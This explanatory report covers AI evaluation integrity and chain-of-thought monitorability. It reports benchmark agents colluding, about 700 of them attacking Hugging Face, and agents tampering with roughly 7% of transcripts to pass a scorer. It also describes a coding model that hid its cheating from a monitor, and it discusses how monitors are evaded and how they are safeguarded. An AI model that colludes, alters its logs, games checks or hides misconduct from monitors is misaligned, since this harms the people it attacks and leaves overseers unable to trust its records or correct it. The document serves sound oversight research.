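In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark contacted one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

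Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They tried to pass anyway, and they tampered with their records because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by improper means. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up such a process-based check.

The 7% figure comes from agents involved in an unusual incident, so it isn't an estimate for agents in general. It is also approximate, because METR had over a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Even so, the finding means evaluators can treat a log of tool calls as independent of what the model writes only if the agent can't alter the log.

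Evaluation awareness can change how agents behave, but the agents here also tried to change the evidence of what they had already done. Protecting that evidence requires a recording system that the agent can't access.

### The dispute over training on process

Supporters of training on process measures can point to experiments in which process supervision taught models to write sounder steps, and to others in which rewarding CIR or SR raised both measures. Goodfire hopes to apply a similar idea to models' internals by using interpretability tools to see what a training example would teach a model, and then changing what the model learns from it.

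thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues for a strict rule against this. Developers should train only on the final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour. Otherwise they teach the model to defeat that technique, and lose sight of what it is doing where they most need to see it.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* takes a middle position. It leaves open whether using these methods in leading models would do more good than harm, but argues that not finding out would clearly be a mistake. It also argues that there is no imminent risk, because the methods would be very awkward to add to companies' current training processes for those models.

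Both sides can be right about the same training run, as in the example where the reasoning got better and the grader got worse. They disagree more sharply about whether developers can improve traces without teaching the model what a monitor looks for. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to do this by rewarding traces that carry information about the output, without using a monitor or any labels for bad behaviour. They sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt, then compare how likely each output is after its own trace with how likely it is on average after all of them:

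reward = (1 / length of output) × log(probability after its own trace / average probability over all the traces)

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of three other traces. The average across all four is 35%, and the reward is log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2. If the output has a probability of 80% after every trace, the reward is 0, because the choice of trace doesn't affect the output's probability.

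A model could raise this reward by developing a private code that links its traces to its outputs. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. They tested the method on a small coding model that had learned in earlier training to hide its cheating from a monitor.

| | Cheating caught | Honest solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% |
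| With the reward alone | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the reward and the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the penalty catches more cheating but also raises many more false alarms. If one solution in ten involved cheating, only 23% of its flags would be right, compared with 52% for the version with the penalty. Longer traces explain little of the gain, since a model rewarded just for writing more had 3.9% of its cheating caught.

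These results are evidence against the view that all training on traces spoils them. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its traces. The strict rule therefore seems right for any measure that an evaluator relies on to catch misconduct. It is a weaker objection to training on a different measure, as long as someone then checks the result with a measure not used in the training.

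### What developers were asked to do

Korbak and colleagues did not ask developers to stop training on traces altogether. They thought a small loss of monitorability might be justified if process supervision made a model behave much better. They asked developers to:

1. develop standard tests of monitorability
2. publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models
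3. take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. This means choosing a version by its monitorability score, so that version needs a fresh test.

OpenAI has largely acted on the first two points. In Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, it released scoring code and most of the datasets from its own tests. It released GPT-6 Astra despite the drop in monitorability, which is compatible with the third point because Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score.

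Astra's design also caused a dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that the model uses "recurrent depth", which sends activations through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes a token. Korbak and colleagues (2025) had suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with such designs and explain their decision in the system card. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of that paper, said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that the EU's code of practice turns the reporting recommended in the paper into a filing to the AI Office.

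Anthropic has disclosed accidents like OpenAI's. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists norms around chain of thought among the highlights of their safety team at Google DeepMind, but that describes the team's research and isn't a commitment about how Google trains its models.

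Traces may become less useful even if a developer never grades them. In March 2026 OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make models better at controlling what their traces contain. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

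### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to keep the measure out of training, but a written policy isn't enough. OpenAI had such a policy and discovered its accidental violations only after building a system that searches training runs for graders with access to traces. Such a search would still miss some of the ways the measure can influence training. Redwood Research notes that developers train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a flaw in one model's traces could pass to its successors.

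Developers can also keep a second measure that they never train on. In the example of the trained grader, the experts' readings were the second measure, and the growing gap between the two scores was the warning. If the experts read 200 traces, their figure of 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 24 points but not one of 3. The second measure also loses value each time the developer changes the training in response to it, so it makes sense to save one test for a single use just before release.

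Independent evaluators have less reason to want a good score. Redwood's questions led OpenAI to add important missing information to its analysis, although OpenAI kept the scale of the training secret for commercial reasons. METR took no payment for its investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its team spent six days at the company with access to unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that, when making judgement calls during editing, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

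Finally, an evaluator can compare different kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend combining behavioural tests with evidence about mechanisms. If a trace reader and a probe each miss 20% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of violations will escape both. If the developer has trained the model against both, they may miss the same violations, and their agreement would be weak evidence. METR could compare the transcripts with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. For the refund agent, an evaluator could check the trace and the shop's log against the bank's record of payments, which the agent cannot edit.
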